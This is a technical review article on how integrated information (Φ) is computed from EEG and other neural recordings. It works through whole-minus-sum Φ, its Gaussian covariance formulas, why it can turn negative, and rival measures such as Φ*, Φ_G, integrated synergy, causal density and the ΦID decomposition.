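# Estimating integrated information (Φ) from multivariate time series: methods, assumptions and reliability

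## Integrated information and what a recording can supply

Integrated information (Φ) measures how much information a system as a whole carries about its own past or future beyond what its parts carry separately. It comes from integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 to explain consciousness. According to IIT, the amount of consciousness in a physical system corresponds to its Φ, so a brain should have a lower Φ in dreamless sleep than when awake.

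That prediction raises the question of whether anyone can compute a trustworthy value of Φ from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a record of voltages from electrodes on the scalp, or from a similar recording inside the brain. Two papers from 2026 give different impressions. *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* computed Φ from the firing of neurons in rodents and found it lower in non-REM sleep than in waking, as the theory predicts, though the value depended heavily on the chosen time window. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* applied a simple version of Φ to brain data from several species under anaesthesia and found that it did not change in humans or macaques and rose in mice and marmosets. In several datasets it was negative, which makes no sense for an amount of integration.

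### The theory in brief

Only a small part of IIT matters for measurement. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) introduced that part using a photodiode and a camera as examples. A photodiode in front of a screen has two states, light and dark, so when it goes dark it rules out one alternative, which is 1 bit of information. A person looking at the same dark screen also enters a single state, but that state rules out a vast number of others, because every frame of every film ever made would have produced a different one. Information in this sense depends on the number of alternatives, not on how complicated the scene looks.

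A camera chip made of a million such photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible states, or a million bits by the same count, yet few people would call it conscious. Its information is not integrated, because the photodiodes have no effect on one another. Someone could cut the chip into a million separate sensors without changing the picture.

To measure integration, one divides the system into parts and compares the information the whole generates with the information the parts generate by themselves. The result depends on where the system is cut. Balduzzi and Tononi consider four on-off units arranged in two unconnected pairs. Within each pair, each unit copies the other's previous state. The whole system generates 4 bits. A cut between the pairs loses no information, because each pair generates 2 bits alone. A cut through both pairs loses all 4 bits, and anyone who looked only at that cut would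 mistake two separate systems for one. The definition of Φ therefore includes a search for the division that loses the least information, called the minimum information partition, which Balduzzi and Tononi describe as the informational "weakest link".

Tononi's group has revised the theory several times since. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version, which uses two quantities where the 2008 version used one. The first, system integrated information (φ_s, with a small phi), is used to select the set of units with a higher value than every set that overlaps it. In the paper's three-unit example, one pair has a φ_s of 0.17, all three units together have 0.13, and a single unit has 0.04, so the pair is selected. The second quantity describes the structure inside the selected set. It is the sum of the integrated information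 of the causes and effects that the set's subsets specify, and of the overlaps among them. Albantakis and colleagues call this sum "structure integrated information", write it as capital Φ, and treat it, rather than φ_s, as the quantity of consciousness.

Most measures for recordings derive from the simpler 2008 definition. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) compared six of them in *Measuring Integrated Information* and traced five back to it. From here on, *exact Φ* means Φ as some published version of IIT defines it, computed from the full set of probabilities with which the system moves from each state to each other state. A *time-series measure* is any version that researchers compute from recorded, undisturbed activity.

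### Terms for describing a recording

A recording is a table of numbers with one column for each electrode (a channel) and a few hundred rows for each second. Explaining how to estimate integrated information from this table requires a few terms from information theory and statistics.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty about a variable and is defined as H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), summed over the values X can take. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.693 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325 because its outcome is easier to guess. *Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Two fair coins share 0.693 nats if one always copies the other,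 and none if they fall independently.

Voltages are continuous, and the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its units. Changing from millivolts to microvolts raises a channel's entropy by log 1000, about 6.9 nats, although nothing in the brain has changed. Mutual information does not depend on the units, so it is much safer to build on. It is also symmetric, meaning that the present carries as much information about the past as the past does about the present. People therefore describe the same measure sometimes as prediction and sometimes as looking back.

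The *lag*, written τ, is the time between the two states. At 250 samples a second, a lag of one sample is 4 milliseconds.

*Covariance* measures how much two channels rise and fall together. For instance, neighbouring electrodes that pick up the same rhythm have a large positive covariance. A covariance matrix collects the values for all pairs, with each channel's own variance on the diagonal, so eight channels need 36 distinct numbers. Variables are *Gaussian* when their values follow the bell curve, both individually and in combination. A voltage tends to do this if it is the sum of many small independent contributions. Gaussian data are convenient because their means and covariances describe them completely, so mutual information can be calculated from the covariances alone.

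A system is *stationary* if its statistics stay the same over the period of analysis. A few minutes of steady anaesthesia may be close to stationary, but an hour in which the patient goes from awake to unconscious is not. A system is *Markovian* if its future depends only on its present state. A board game in which the next square depends only on the current square and the dice is Markovian. A single voltage that oscillates ten times a second is not, because when it crosses zero it may be rising or falling, and only the preceding values show which.

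Finally, a *vector autoregressive (VAR) model* represents each channel as a sum of the past values of all channels, each multiplied by a fixed weight, plus random noise. With two channels, the first equation might be x₁(t) = 0.4·x₁(t−1) + 0.4·x₂(t−1) + noise. This model uses only one past step, so its *model order*, p, is 1 and it is Markovian. A model with p = 3 uses three past steps, so the present state alone no longer determines the probabilities of the next state.

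### Why the 2008 measure does not fit most recordings

The 2008 measure requires the probability of each possible previous state given the system's current state, assuming that all previous states were equally likely beforehand. This assumption, the *maximum entropy distribution*, represents complete ignorance about the past. Balduzzi and Tononi treat it as an experiment that puts the system into each of its possible states in turn, runs it for one step, and records which starting states lead to the one observed. Their example has three units, each of which fires only if both of the others fired a moment earlier. The state in which only the third unit fires has one possible predecessor out of eight, so it generates 3 bits of information. The silent state has four possible predecessors and generates 1 bit.

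An EEG voltage has no finite list of states to run through in this way. A uniform distribution over an unlimited range of voltages is also impossible, because giving every value the same positive probability density would make the total probability infinite instead of 1. A uniform distribution does exist over a closed and bounded range, but Barrett and Mediano (2019) point out in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that nobody can state precise absolute limits for a neuron's membrane potential, the voltage across its outer membrane. Gaussian variables have no such limits either, because the tails of a bell curve never end. An analyst can sort the voltages into a few levels, such as high and low, but then has to choose the levels.

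Systems with memory pose a separate difficulty. In a Markovian system, imposing a present state is enough to determine the probabilities of the next one. In any other system, one must also choose the earlier states, and the maximum entropy assumption does not specify how. In *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, Barrett and Seth (2011) listed three options but saw no obvious way to choose among them. One could make all the past states random and independent, set every past state except the latest to zero, or randomise one past state and derive the others from a model.

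Coarse recording can create memory where the underlying process has none. Barrett and Mediano imagine a quantity that moves up or down by one unit at random, and an observer who notes only whether it is above some threshold. The chance that it stays above depends on how far above it is. The observer's two-valued record omits this distance, but earlier entries give clues to it. Barrett and Mediano cite evidence of such memory in the brain at scales from the EEG down to currents through single membrane channels, and conclude that Φ has no definite value for systems of this kind.

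Even with a finite number of levels and no memory, the analyst would still need the probability of every transition from every state. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective*, consider these probabilities nearly impossible to estimate in a real neural system, since some states may never occur during the observation. For example, 64 electrodes with two levels each have 2^64 joint states, and a recording at 250 samples a second would need more than two billion years to include each state once. IIT 4.0 also requires discrete time steps, a finite set of states, and transition probabilities that come from intervening on the system.

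### From what a system could do to what it does

In 2011, Barrett and Seth replaced the hypothetical past with the *empirical distribution*, the probabilities with which the system's states occur in its own undisturbed activity. Their measure quantifies how much information the present state gives about the actual state a lag τ earlier. It requires no perturbation, and it can be applied to continuous voltages and to systems with memory. In practice it does require stationarity, because an analyst who pools samples from different moments assumes that they all come from the same distribution.

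Barrett and Seth tested how much replacing the maximum entropy distribution with the empirical one changes Φ, using simulated networks of eight units with Gaussian noise. For the comparison, they extended the 2008 measure to continuous variables by fixing the maximum entropy distribution from each unit's own variance. The two versions agreed exactly for a one-way chain and a one-way ring, and they were close for most other networks (0.128 against 0.131 nats for a two-way ring). In one network, though, the empirical version gave 0.250 nats and the other 0.125, because the two distributions led to different weakest divisions. The agreement is encouraging, but it was shown only for small linear networks whose constant noise keeps them moving through their range of states.

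A system that never changes state behaves differently. Suppose two units that copy each other, one of the pairs described earlier, are both permanently off. By the 2008 definition, this pair generates 2 bits of integrated information, because only one of four equally likely starting states leads to both units being off, and neither unit alone rules out any starting state. A recording of the pair contains only one state. Its entropy is zero, so its mutual information is zero, and any measure that subtracts the parts' mutual information from the whole's is also zero.

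Barrett and Seth acknowledge this change of meaning. They say the older measure reflects a system's capacity, or what it could do, while theirs reflects a process, or what it has done. They add that the distinction blurs over long samples if the system eventually visits every state available to it. They also suggest, citing William James, that a process might be the better candidate for consciousness. Mediano and colleagues describe the same change as a shift from mechanism to dynamics. Proponents of IIT object to it. Albantakis and colleagues hold that information should be evaluated against the uniform distribution of possible states, not an observed one, because how much a system exists for itself cannot depend on an observer. In 2019, Barrett and Mediano agreed that an empirical distribution cannot support a fundamental Φ. A system's statistics might change the moment the recording stops,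 so nobody could know that the recording covered everything the system was able to do.

The exchange also has a mathematical drawback. Under the maximum entropy distribution, the units' earlier states are independent, so the entropies of the parts add up to the entropy of the whole. Real channels are correlated, so their entropies don't add up this way, and two formulas that were equivalent in 2008 become different measures. Barrett and Seth preferred the formula that subtracts the sum of the parts' mutual information across the lag from that of the whole. They called it Φ_E, though *whole-minus-sum Φ* is more descriptive. Oizumi and colleagues objected that it can be negative, which the 2008 measure never is. For example, if two channels are perfect copies, the pair carries no more information about its past than either channel does, but the formula subtracts that amount twice.

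Anyone who reports a Φ value from a recording therefore has two questions to answer. The first is how close the value is to what the same formula would give with unlimited data from the same stationary process. The second is whether the formula captures the integration that the theory is about. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) draws a parallel with transfer entropy, a measure of how much one signal's past helps to predict another signal. The usual estimates of transfer entropy are known to converge on the true value as data accumulate. But the transfer entropy between two EEG channels is only a proxy for the flow of information between the patches of cortex beneath them, because no precise mathematical link connects the two. For the silent pair of units, zero is exactly the right value for the recording, and more data would not change it, but it does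 not capture the integration, which the 2008 measure puts at 2 bits.

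## Calculating Φ from covariances

To write whole-minus-sum Φ as a formula, let X be the whole system and M₁ and M₂ the two parts of a bipartition. Barrett and Seth define

φ = I(X(t−τ); X(t)) − I(M₁(t−τ); M₁(t)) − I(M₂(t−τ); M₂(t)).

This φ (not the φ_s of IIT 4.0) is calculated for a single partition of the system. Φ is the value of φ at the minimum information partition. Finding that partition raises separate difficulties, which are discussed later. A two-channel system can be partitioned in only one way, so its φ and Φ are equal.

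### The Gaussian formula

The entropy of n Gaussian channels with covariance matrix S is ½ log det S + ½ n log(2πe). The determinant det S reflects how widely the channels' joint values spread. For one channel, it is the variance. For two channels with variances v₁ and v₂ and correlation ρ, it is v₁v₂(1 − ρ²), which shrinks as the correlation strengthens.

In the mutual information between past and present, H(past) − H(past|present), the terms in log(2πe) cancel, which leaves

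I = ½ log (det S / det P).

Here P is the *partial covariance*, meaning the covariance left over in the past state after the best linear prediction of it from the present state. Its formula is

P = S − L S⁻¹ Lᵀ,

where S⁻¹ is the inverse of S and Lᵀ is the transpose of L. L is the lagged covariance matrix: its entry in row i and column j is the covariance of channel i at time t−τ with channel j at time t. For a single channel that has a correlation of r with its own earlier values, all this reduces to I = −½ log(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.144 nats, and one of 0.9 gives 0.830.

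The formula fails if the present state determines the past state exactly, because det P is then zero and the information is infinite. Barrett and Seth therefore exclude systems without noise. The formula also fails if one channel is an exact combination of the others, since S then has no inverse. This can easily happen with EEG, because many laboratories subtract the average of all electrodes from each one, which makes the channels sum to zero at every moment. The analyst then has to drop at least one channel.

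### From a recording to a number

In practice the calculation goes as follows.

1. Choose a stretch of recording that is roughly stationary, a set of channels and a lag τ, and subtract each channel's mean.
2. Compute S by averaging, over all time points, the product of each pair of channels at the same moment.
3. Compute L in the same way, but with the first channel of each pair taken τ samples earlier. Eight channels give 64 entries, because the covariance of channel 1's past with channel 2's present need not equal the reverse.
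4. Compute P, and from det S and det P the information that the whole carries.
5. For a given bipartition, pick out the rows and columns of S and L that belong to each part, and repeat step 4 on each of these smaller matrices.
6. Subtract the parts' information from the whole's to get φ, repeat for the other bipartitions, and report φ for the weakest one.

In step 5, each part needs its own P, computed from the S and L for that part alone. A block from the whole system's P would be wrong, because it describes how well the *whole* system's present state predicts that part's past.

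The other route goes through a model. An analyst fits a VAR model to the data, or a theorist simply writes one down, and the covariances follow from the weights. With a model order of 1,

x(t) = A x(t−1) + ε(t),

where A contains the coupling weights and ε is noise with covariance matrix N. In a stationary system x(t) and x(t−1) have the same covariance S, and the new noise is independent of the earlier state, so taking the covariance of both sides gives

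S = A S Aᵀ + N.

This is the discrete-time Lyapunov equation, which standard software solves for S in one command. The lagged covariance at lag 1 is L = S Aᵀ, and the calculation then continues at step 4. The model must be stable, meaning every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in absolute value, so disturbances die away.

For higher model orders, Barrett and Seth stack the present state and several past ones into one vector that obeys a model of order 1. With eight channels and p = 3, stacking four successive states gives a vector of 32 numbers, and the blocks of its covariance matrix contain S and the lagged covariances at lags of up to three samples. They use the stacked vector only to obtain these matrices. Φ still relates the present to a single past state, even when the model uses three past states to predict the present.

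With a model order of 1 and a lag of one sample, both routes give the same Φ, apart from small effects at the ends of the recording, because the least-squares fit calculates A and N from the same S and L that the direct route uses. At longer lags the results can differ, because the direct route uses the covariance measured at that lag, while the model route uses the covariance implied by the fitted weights.

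Barrett and Seth checked the direct route against the exact answer on their eight-unit networks, with connection weights of 0.25 and independent noise. For the two-way ring, whose exact Φ is 0.128 nats, ten simulated recordings of 3,000 samples gave a mean of 0.122 and a standard deviation of 0.008. The exact Φ is 0.032 for the one-way chain and 0.065 for the one-way ring, about a quarter and a half of the value for the two-way ring. Cutting the chain, the one-way ring and the two-way ring into two connected halves severs one, two and four connections respectively, so Φ is close to proportional to the number of connections cut in these networks.

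### Φ_AR and prediction error

The formula returns a number whether or not the data are Gaussian, but if they are not, the number is not a difference between mutual informations. Barrett and Seth call it Φ_AR, for "auto-regressive Φ", and interpret it in terms of linear regression.

Suppose one predicts the past state from the present state by linear regression, X(t−τ) = B X(t) + E, where B is a matrix of regression weights and E is the prediction error. One does the same for each part, using only that part's present state. The covariance matrix of E is exactly the partial covariance P, whatever the distribution of the data, so

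φ_AR = ½ log (det S / det S_E) − Σₖ ½ log (det Sₖ / det S_Eₖ),

where S_E is the covariance matrix of the whole system's prediction errors, and Sₖ and S_Eₖ are the matrices for part k and its errors. Each term measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much the prediction reduces the spread of the past state. For one channel the term is −½ log(1 − R²), with R² the share of the variance that the regression explains. Φ_AR is therefore the amount by which linear predictions from the whole outdo the separate linear predictions from the parts.

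Φ_AR equals whole-minus-sum Φ when the data are Gaussian. Otherwise it measures only linear dependence, and how much this limitation matters for brain signals has to be assessed separately.

Papers sometimes use the same name for different quantities. Toker and Sommer (2016), in *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition*, divide φ_AR by a normalisation factor and report the quotient. Barrett and Seth use such a factor only to choose the partition, then report the unnormalised φ_AR in nats. Toker and Sommer also recommend Φ_AR for non-Gaussian data such as spike timings because, they say, it needs no covariance matrices. This can't be a real advantage, since the regression and the covariance formula use the same statistics and give the same result.

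### Two nodes worked through

A model with two nodes is small enough to solve by hand. Mediano and colleagues used it in their 2018 comparison of measures:

x₁(t) = 0.4 x₁(t−1) + 0.4 x₂(t−1) + ε₁(t)

x₂(t) = 0.4 x₁(t−1) + 0.4 x₂(t−1) + ε₂(t)

Each noise term has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them, c, can represent the influence of a common source on both nodes. The lag is one step.

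By symmetry both nodes have the same variance, v, and there is one covariance between them, w. The Lyapunov equation then comes down to two lines:

v = 0.32(v + w) + 1

w = 0.32(v + w) + c

Adding them gives v + w = (1 + c)/0.36, and subtracting them gives v − w = 1 − c. For c = 0, v is 1.889 and w is 0.889. All four entries of L are 0.4(v + w), or 1.111.

For the whole, det S = v² − w² = 2.778. In this model P equals the noise covariance matrix, whose determinant is 1 when c = 0. The whole therefore carries ½ log 2.778 = 0.511 nats.

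For one node, the variance left after prediction is 1.889 − 1.111²/1.889 = 1.235. The node carries ½ log(1.889/1.235) = 0.212 nats about its own past. Summed over the two nodes, this is 0.425 nats, so Φ = 0.511 − 0.425 = 0.086.

Repeating the calculation with other values of c gives the following, with all information in nats.

| Noise correlation c | Correlation between the nodes | Whole | Each node | Φ |
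|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.511 | 0.212 | 0.086 |
| 0.152 | 0.58 | 0.511 | 0.255 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.511 | 0.357 | −0.203 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.511 | 0.479 | −0.447 |

The coupling weights are the same in every row and only the noise differs, yet Φ falls to zero at c ≈ 0.15 and then becomes increasingly negative.

The sum of the two nodes is 0.8 times its previous value plus noise, and their difference is just noise that is independent from one step to the next. All the information that the system carries from one step to the next is therefore in the sum, whose correlation across the lag is 0.8 whatever c is. This gives −½ log(1 − 0.64) = 0.511 nats, which is why the column for the whole never changes. A single node is an imperfect copy of the sum, and with independent noise it carries less than half of the 0.511 nats. As c approaches 1, the nodes become identical, each one carries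 nearly all of the 0.511 nats, and Φ approaches −0.511.

Another weakness is that Φ changes with the choice of coordinates, which Barrett and Seth count against treating it as a physical quantity. Using the sum and the difference of the two nodes as the channels loses no information, since one can recover the original nodes from them. But the sum alone carries 0.511 nats and the difference carries none, so Φ is exactly zero for every value of c. This matters in practice for EEG, because recording the difference between neighbouring electrodes, instead of each electrode against a common reference, is such a change of coordinates.

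Φ can also be negative without shared noise. With c fixed at 0, Φ is 0.039 when all four weights are 0.2, 0.095 when they are 0.35, 0.086 at 0.4 and −0.018 at 0.45. It then falls without limit as the weights approach 0.5, where the system stops being stationary. Mediano and colleagues likewise found that Φ does not rise steadily with coupling strength in this model. Strong connections ought to raise an index of integration, but they can push Φ below zero because they make the nodes resemble each other.

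### What a negative value means

The usual explanation distinguishes redundancy from synergy. Information is redundant if each of several sources provides it on its own, and synergistic if it is available only from the sources together. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) splits the information that several sources give about a target into nonnegative redundant, unique and synergistic amounts. With this split, the paper explains that an older measure, interaction information, is sometimes negative because it mixes redundancy and synergy.

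*Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) classifies information by its form in both the past and the future, because a system that evolves over time has several parts at both times. For two parts, information at each time can be redundant, unique to part 1, unique to part 2 or synergistic, which makes 16 combinations. When whole-minus-sum Φ is written in these terms, six combinations cancel, nine remain with a plus sign, and one has a minus sign. The one with a minus sign is the information that both parts hold in the past and both still hold in the future. It occurs once in the total for the whole and once in each part's total, so the subtraction removes it twice.

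Adding the doubly subtracted information back once tests this explanation. *Beyond integrated information* (2019), an earlier version of the same work, reports that the corrected measure tends to zero at high noise correlation and no longer turns negative there. For the two nodes above, each node's past predicts either node's future equally well. If the redundancy is taken to be that common amount of information, the corrected values are 0.298 nats at c = 0 and 0.032 nats at c = 0.9. This choice follows a result in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) that, for a broad class of Gaussian systems, the redundancy equals the information provided by the less informative source. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of redundancy, and another definition would give other corrected values.

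Whether or not the negative values are a fault, they come from the subtraction. Toker and Sommer instead attribute them to the entropy of continuous variables, which can be negative. That can't be the reason, because mutual information is never negative, even for continuous variables, and two identical channels whose past predicts their future give a negative Φ even if they are on-off signals, whose entropies are never negative.

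Whether a negative value is a fault depends on what Φ is used for. Toker and Sommer, like Oizumi and colleagues before them, hold that integrated information by its nature cannot be negative, so in their view a formula that yields −0.447 has failed. Their case is strong if Φ is meant to measure the amount of consciousness. Setting negative values to zero would not help, because it would treat the two-node systems with c = 0.5 and c = 0.9 as if they had no connections.

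In their 2018 comparison, Mediano and colleagues suggest keeping the formula but reading Φ as net synergy, that is, synergy minus redundancy. A negative value then means that redundancy exceeds synergy. On this reading, a positive Φ is enough to conclude that the whole predicts better than the parts do, but a zero or negative Φ does not rule this out. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) illustrates why with a small system that has one bit of synergy and one bit of redundancy. Its whole-minus-sum difference is zero, as it would be if neither were present.

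The imbalance also grows with the number of parts. With three parts, information common to all of them is counted once in the whole but subtracted three times. Under the atomic partition, eight identical channels would give a Φ of minus seven times the information that one channel carries. Recordings with many similar channels are therefore especially likely to give negative values.

"Synergy minus redundancy" is itself only a loose description. The nine combinations with a plus sign include information that moves from one part to the other, which is not synergy in the usual sense. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues give three systems of two on-off units that make the point:

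- One unit's next state copies the other unit's present state, and everything else is random.
- One unit's next state records whether the two present states differ, and everything else is random.
- Both next states are random, except that they differ from each other exactly when the present states do.

Whole-minus-sum Φ is 1 bit for all three systems. In the copying system, all of it is transfer, with no synergy. In the system that preserves only whether the units differ, all of it is information that neither unit has alone at either time.

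Net synergy is worth measuring, and for that purpose the formula needs at most a more careful description. But net synergy is a poor measure of how integrated a system is. If Φ falls when a patient loses consciousness, the parts of the brain may be exchanging less information, or their activity may have become more synchronized, and the value of Φ alone cannot distinguish the two. This is largely why other researchers changed the definition so that Φ could not be negative.

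## Rival definitions and how they behave on the same networks

Every alternative to whole-minus-sum Φ uses the probabilities that link a system's past state to its present state, but in different ways. Oizumi and colleagues require that any such measure never be negative and never exceed the mutual information between the whole system's past and present (*lagged information*). The upper limit follows from treating integrated information as a share of the information the whole system carries. Whole-minus-sum Φ stays within this limit but can be negative.

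### Stochastic interaction and geometric Φ_G

Stochastic interaction, written Φ̃, is the other formula that Barrett and Seth derived from the 2008 measure. It measures how much the uncertainty about the past grows when one looks at the parts separately. For a single bipartition,

φ̃ = H(M₁(t−τ)|M₁(t)) + H(M₂(t−τ)|M₂(t)) − H(X(t−τ)|X(t)).

For Gaussian data, this becomes ½ log (det P₁ det P₂ / det P), where P₁ and P₂ are the partial covariances of the two parts. It is as easy to compute as φ and is never negative.

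The weakness of stochastic interaction (φ̃) is that it equals φ plus the mutual information between the two parts at the same moment, so it can be positive when nothing passes between them. If two nodes have no connections and no memory, but their noise has a correlation of 0.9, their present state carries no information about their past. The lagged information is therefore zero, yet φ̃ is 0.830 nats, which exceeds the upper bound that the lagged information sets on integrated information.

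To exclude such simultaneous correlations, Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari (2015), in *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry*, proposed geometric integrated information, Φ_G. It compares the actual process, p, with the closest process, q, in which the parts do not influence one another over time. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log (p/q), which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The definition is

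Φ_G = min D(p‖q), subject to q(M_k(t)|X(t−τ)) = q(M_k(t)|M_k(t−τ)) for every part k.

Under q, the past of one part does not help to predict another part, given that other part's own past. The parts may still be correlated at any given moment.

Stricter conditions on q produce two of the earlier quantities. If q must make the past and present independent, the minimum is the lagged information. If q must remove both the influences between parts and the correlations between present states that the past does not explain, the minimum is φ̃. Φ_G places a looser condition on q than either of these, so its closest q is at least as close to p, and Φ_G never exceeds either quantity.

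For a VAR model of order 1 with weights A, noise covariance N and covariance S, one looks for weights A′ that have no connections between the parts and minimise

½ log (det N′ / det N), where N′ = N + (A − A′) S (A − A′)ᵀ.

There is no general formula for the best A′, so a computer has to search for it. In the two-node model with all weights at 0.4, the best A′ raises each node's self-connection to 0.62 because the node's own past has to compensate for the missing input from the other node. Φ_G is then 0.206 nats.

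### Decoder-based Φ*

In their earlier work, Oizumi and colleagues imagined someone who tries to recover the past state from the present one using a model that ignores all interactions between the parts:

q(X(t)|X(t−τ)) = p(M₁(t)|M₁(t−τ)) · p(M₂(t)|M₂(t−τ)).

This is *mismatched decoding*. The information it recovers is I*, and the loss is Φ* = I − I*, where I is the lagged information. To find I*, one maximises the following expression over a number β, with x standing for past states and x′ for present ones:

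Ĩ(β) = −Σ p(x′) log Σ p(x) q(x′|x)^β + Σ p(x, x′) log q(x′|x)^β.

For continuous data, integrals replace the sums. If q were the true model and β were 1, Ĩ would equal I. A smaller β gives the decoder's model less weight, and the best value for the two nodes with independent noise is about 0.88. A wrong model cannot recover more information than the true one, and setting β to zero recovers none, so I* lies between 0 and I. Φ* therefore meets both requirements. It also equals the 2008 measure if the maximum entropy distribution is restored.

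The Gaussian version needs care, because Mediano and colleagues found that the formula Oizumi and colleagues had given for it was wrong. They derived a new one and confirmed it by numerical integration. In the notation used here, let K contain the weights with which each part's past predicts its own present, with zeros between parts. Let T contain the covariances of the errors of those predictions, again with zeros between parts. With W = KᵀT⁻¹K and Q = S⁻¹ + βW, the corrected formula is

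Ĩ(β) = ½ log det(QS) + β tr(T⁻¹KL) − ½ tr[S(βW + β²T⁻¹KQ⁻¹KᵀT⁻¹)],

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and L is the lagged covariance matrix. The simulations of Oizumi and colleagues match the corrected formula, so the error was probably in the written equation and not in their code. Anyone who programmed Φ* from that equation should check the result. Mediano and colleagues also proved that Ĩ(β) has only one maximum in the Gaussian case, so a simple search over β will find it.

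### Integrated synergy and causal density

Virgil Griffith proposed integrated synergy, ψ, in 2014. It subtracts from the lagged information everything that the parts' past states provide separately about the whole's present state:

ψ = I(X(t−τ); X(t)) − I_∪(M₁(t−τ), M₂(t−τ); X(t)).

The last term, the *union information*, counts information only once when both parts provide it. Computing it requires a definition of redundancy. For Gaussian systems, Mediano and colleagues used the *minimum mutual information* (MMI) rule, which sets the redundancy equal to the information that the less informative part provides. The union information then equals the information that the more informative part provides, and ψ has a closed formula. With this rule, ψ is never negative and never exceeds the lagged information.

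A serious flaw of this Gaussian version is that ψ can be positive for a system with no integration. As Mediano and colleagues note, synergy under the MMI rule is the information the weaker source adds when the stronger one is already known. A source can add information even if the two don't interact. Take two disconnected nodes, each of which keeps 0.8 of its previous value and receives its own independent noise. Each carries 0.511 nats about its own past and the pair carries 1.022, so ψ is 0.511 nats. With this rule, ψ meets both numerical bounds but fails the simpler requirement that a disconnected system should score zero.

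Causal density takes another approach. It is an average of transfer entropies, each of which measures how much one part's past helps to predict another part's present when one already knows the past of every other part, including the one being predicted:

CD = average over i ≠ j of I(M_i(t−τ); M_j(t) | the past of all parts except M_i).

For Gaussian data, each term is half the logarithm of a ratio: the prediction error variance without M_i as a predictor, divided by the variance with it. For parts with several channels, the determinants of the error covariance matrices replace the variances. Each term lies between zero and the lagged information, so the average does too.

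Some papers, however, define causal density as the sum of the terms. Oizumi and colleagues give an example with two on-off units, each of which switches on if exactly one of the two was on a moment earlier. Each unit's past provides 1 bit about the other's next state, but it is the same bit, so the sum counts it twice and gives 2 bits when the lagged information is only 1 bit.

| Measure | Can be negative? | Bounded by lagged information? | Closed Gaussian formula? | Same if time runs backwards? |
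|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stochastic interaction Φ̃ | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Φ* | No | Yes | No, needs a search over β | No |
| Φ_G | No | Yes | No, needs a search over A′ | Yes |
| ψ (MMI) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Causal density (average) | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column affects how one describes a result, because ψ can depend on whether the present is used to predict the future or to infer the past, while whole-minus-sum Φ is the same in both directions. Suppose one node adds up the earlier values of both nodes and the other is pure noise. Predicting the future requires both nodes, so ψ is positive in that direction. The first node alone contains all the information the present holds about the past, so ψ is zero when inferring the past.

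*Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) treats each measure as the error made by approximating a system as two parts that evolve separately. Four choices define such a measure: how to construct the approximation, which probability distributions to compare, what to assume about the past state, and how to measure the difference. Combining the options gives several hundred measures. Only a handful have the basic properties Tegmark required, such as never being negative and being practical to compute, and some of those are identical. Stochastic interaction is among the remaining measures. The scheme doesn't cover Φ_G and ψ, so the shortlist doesn't settle which measure to use.

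### Sixteen kinds of lagged information

Splitting lagged information into sixteen combinations explained the negative values of whole-minus-sum Φ, and it also helps explain why these measures disagree. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) presents the developed version of this framework, ΦID, in which the sixteen combinations are called atoms. For instance, the atom Un¹→Un² is information that only part 1 held and that only part 2 holds afterwards. Red→Red is information that both parts held and both still hold.

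The 2025 paper sorts the atoms into six groups:

- *Storage* keeps information in the same form (four atoms).
- *Transfer* moves it from one part to the other (two atoms).
- *Copy* turns information held by one part into information held by both (two atoms).
- *Erasure* removes one of two copies (two atoms).
- *Downward causation* turns information that only the parts together held into information that single parts hold (three atoms).
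- *Upward causation* does the reverse (three atoms).

Mediano and colleagues then asked how whole-minus-sum Φ, ψ, Φ_G and causal density would respond to a system that contained just one of these atoms. Each measure responds to a different set of atoms. For example, in one of the systems described earlier, both next states are random except that they preserve whether the two units differ. Whole-minus-sum Φ is 1 bit for that system, but causal density is zero because neither unit's next state alone can be predicted, even from both past states. Mediano and colleagues conclude that the measures are not approximations of the same underlying quantity.

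The framework also suggests a repair, which is the correction described earlier: adding Red→Red back once. Under the MMI rule, the revised measure for two parts is

Φ_R = I(X(t−τ); X(t)) − Σᵢ I(Mᵢ(t−τ); Mᵢ(t)) + min over i, j of I(Mᵢ(t−τ); Mⱼ(t)).

The last term is the smallest of the four mutual informations between the past of either part and the future of either part. In the 2025 paper's simulations of a whole-brain model, whole-minus-sum Φ turned sharply negative at about the same coupling strength at which Φ_R peaked. A researcher using only whole-minus-sum Φ would therefore conclude that the model was least integrated at about the point where Φ_R shows it was most integrated.

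This repair requires a definition of redundancy, which the data alone do not determine. Finding the sixteen atoms takes sixteen equations. Ordinary mutual informations provide nine, and a rule for redundancy about a single target provides six more. The last usually comes from defining Red→Red directly, though *Beyond integrated information* shows that a definition of unique information or synergy would work equally well. Researchers have proposed several redundancy rules, including one in *Decomposing past and future* (2023) based on which possibilities each observation rules out. Mediano and colleagues compare choosing a rule to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics and advise checking results under more than one. When they did so on 1,053 datasets from many fields, the values of Φ_R under two rules had a rank correlation of 0.95. This is encouraging for comparisons between systems, though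 the values themselves can differ even when their rank correlation is high.

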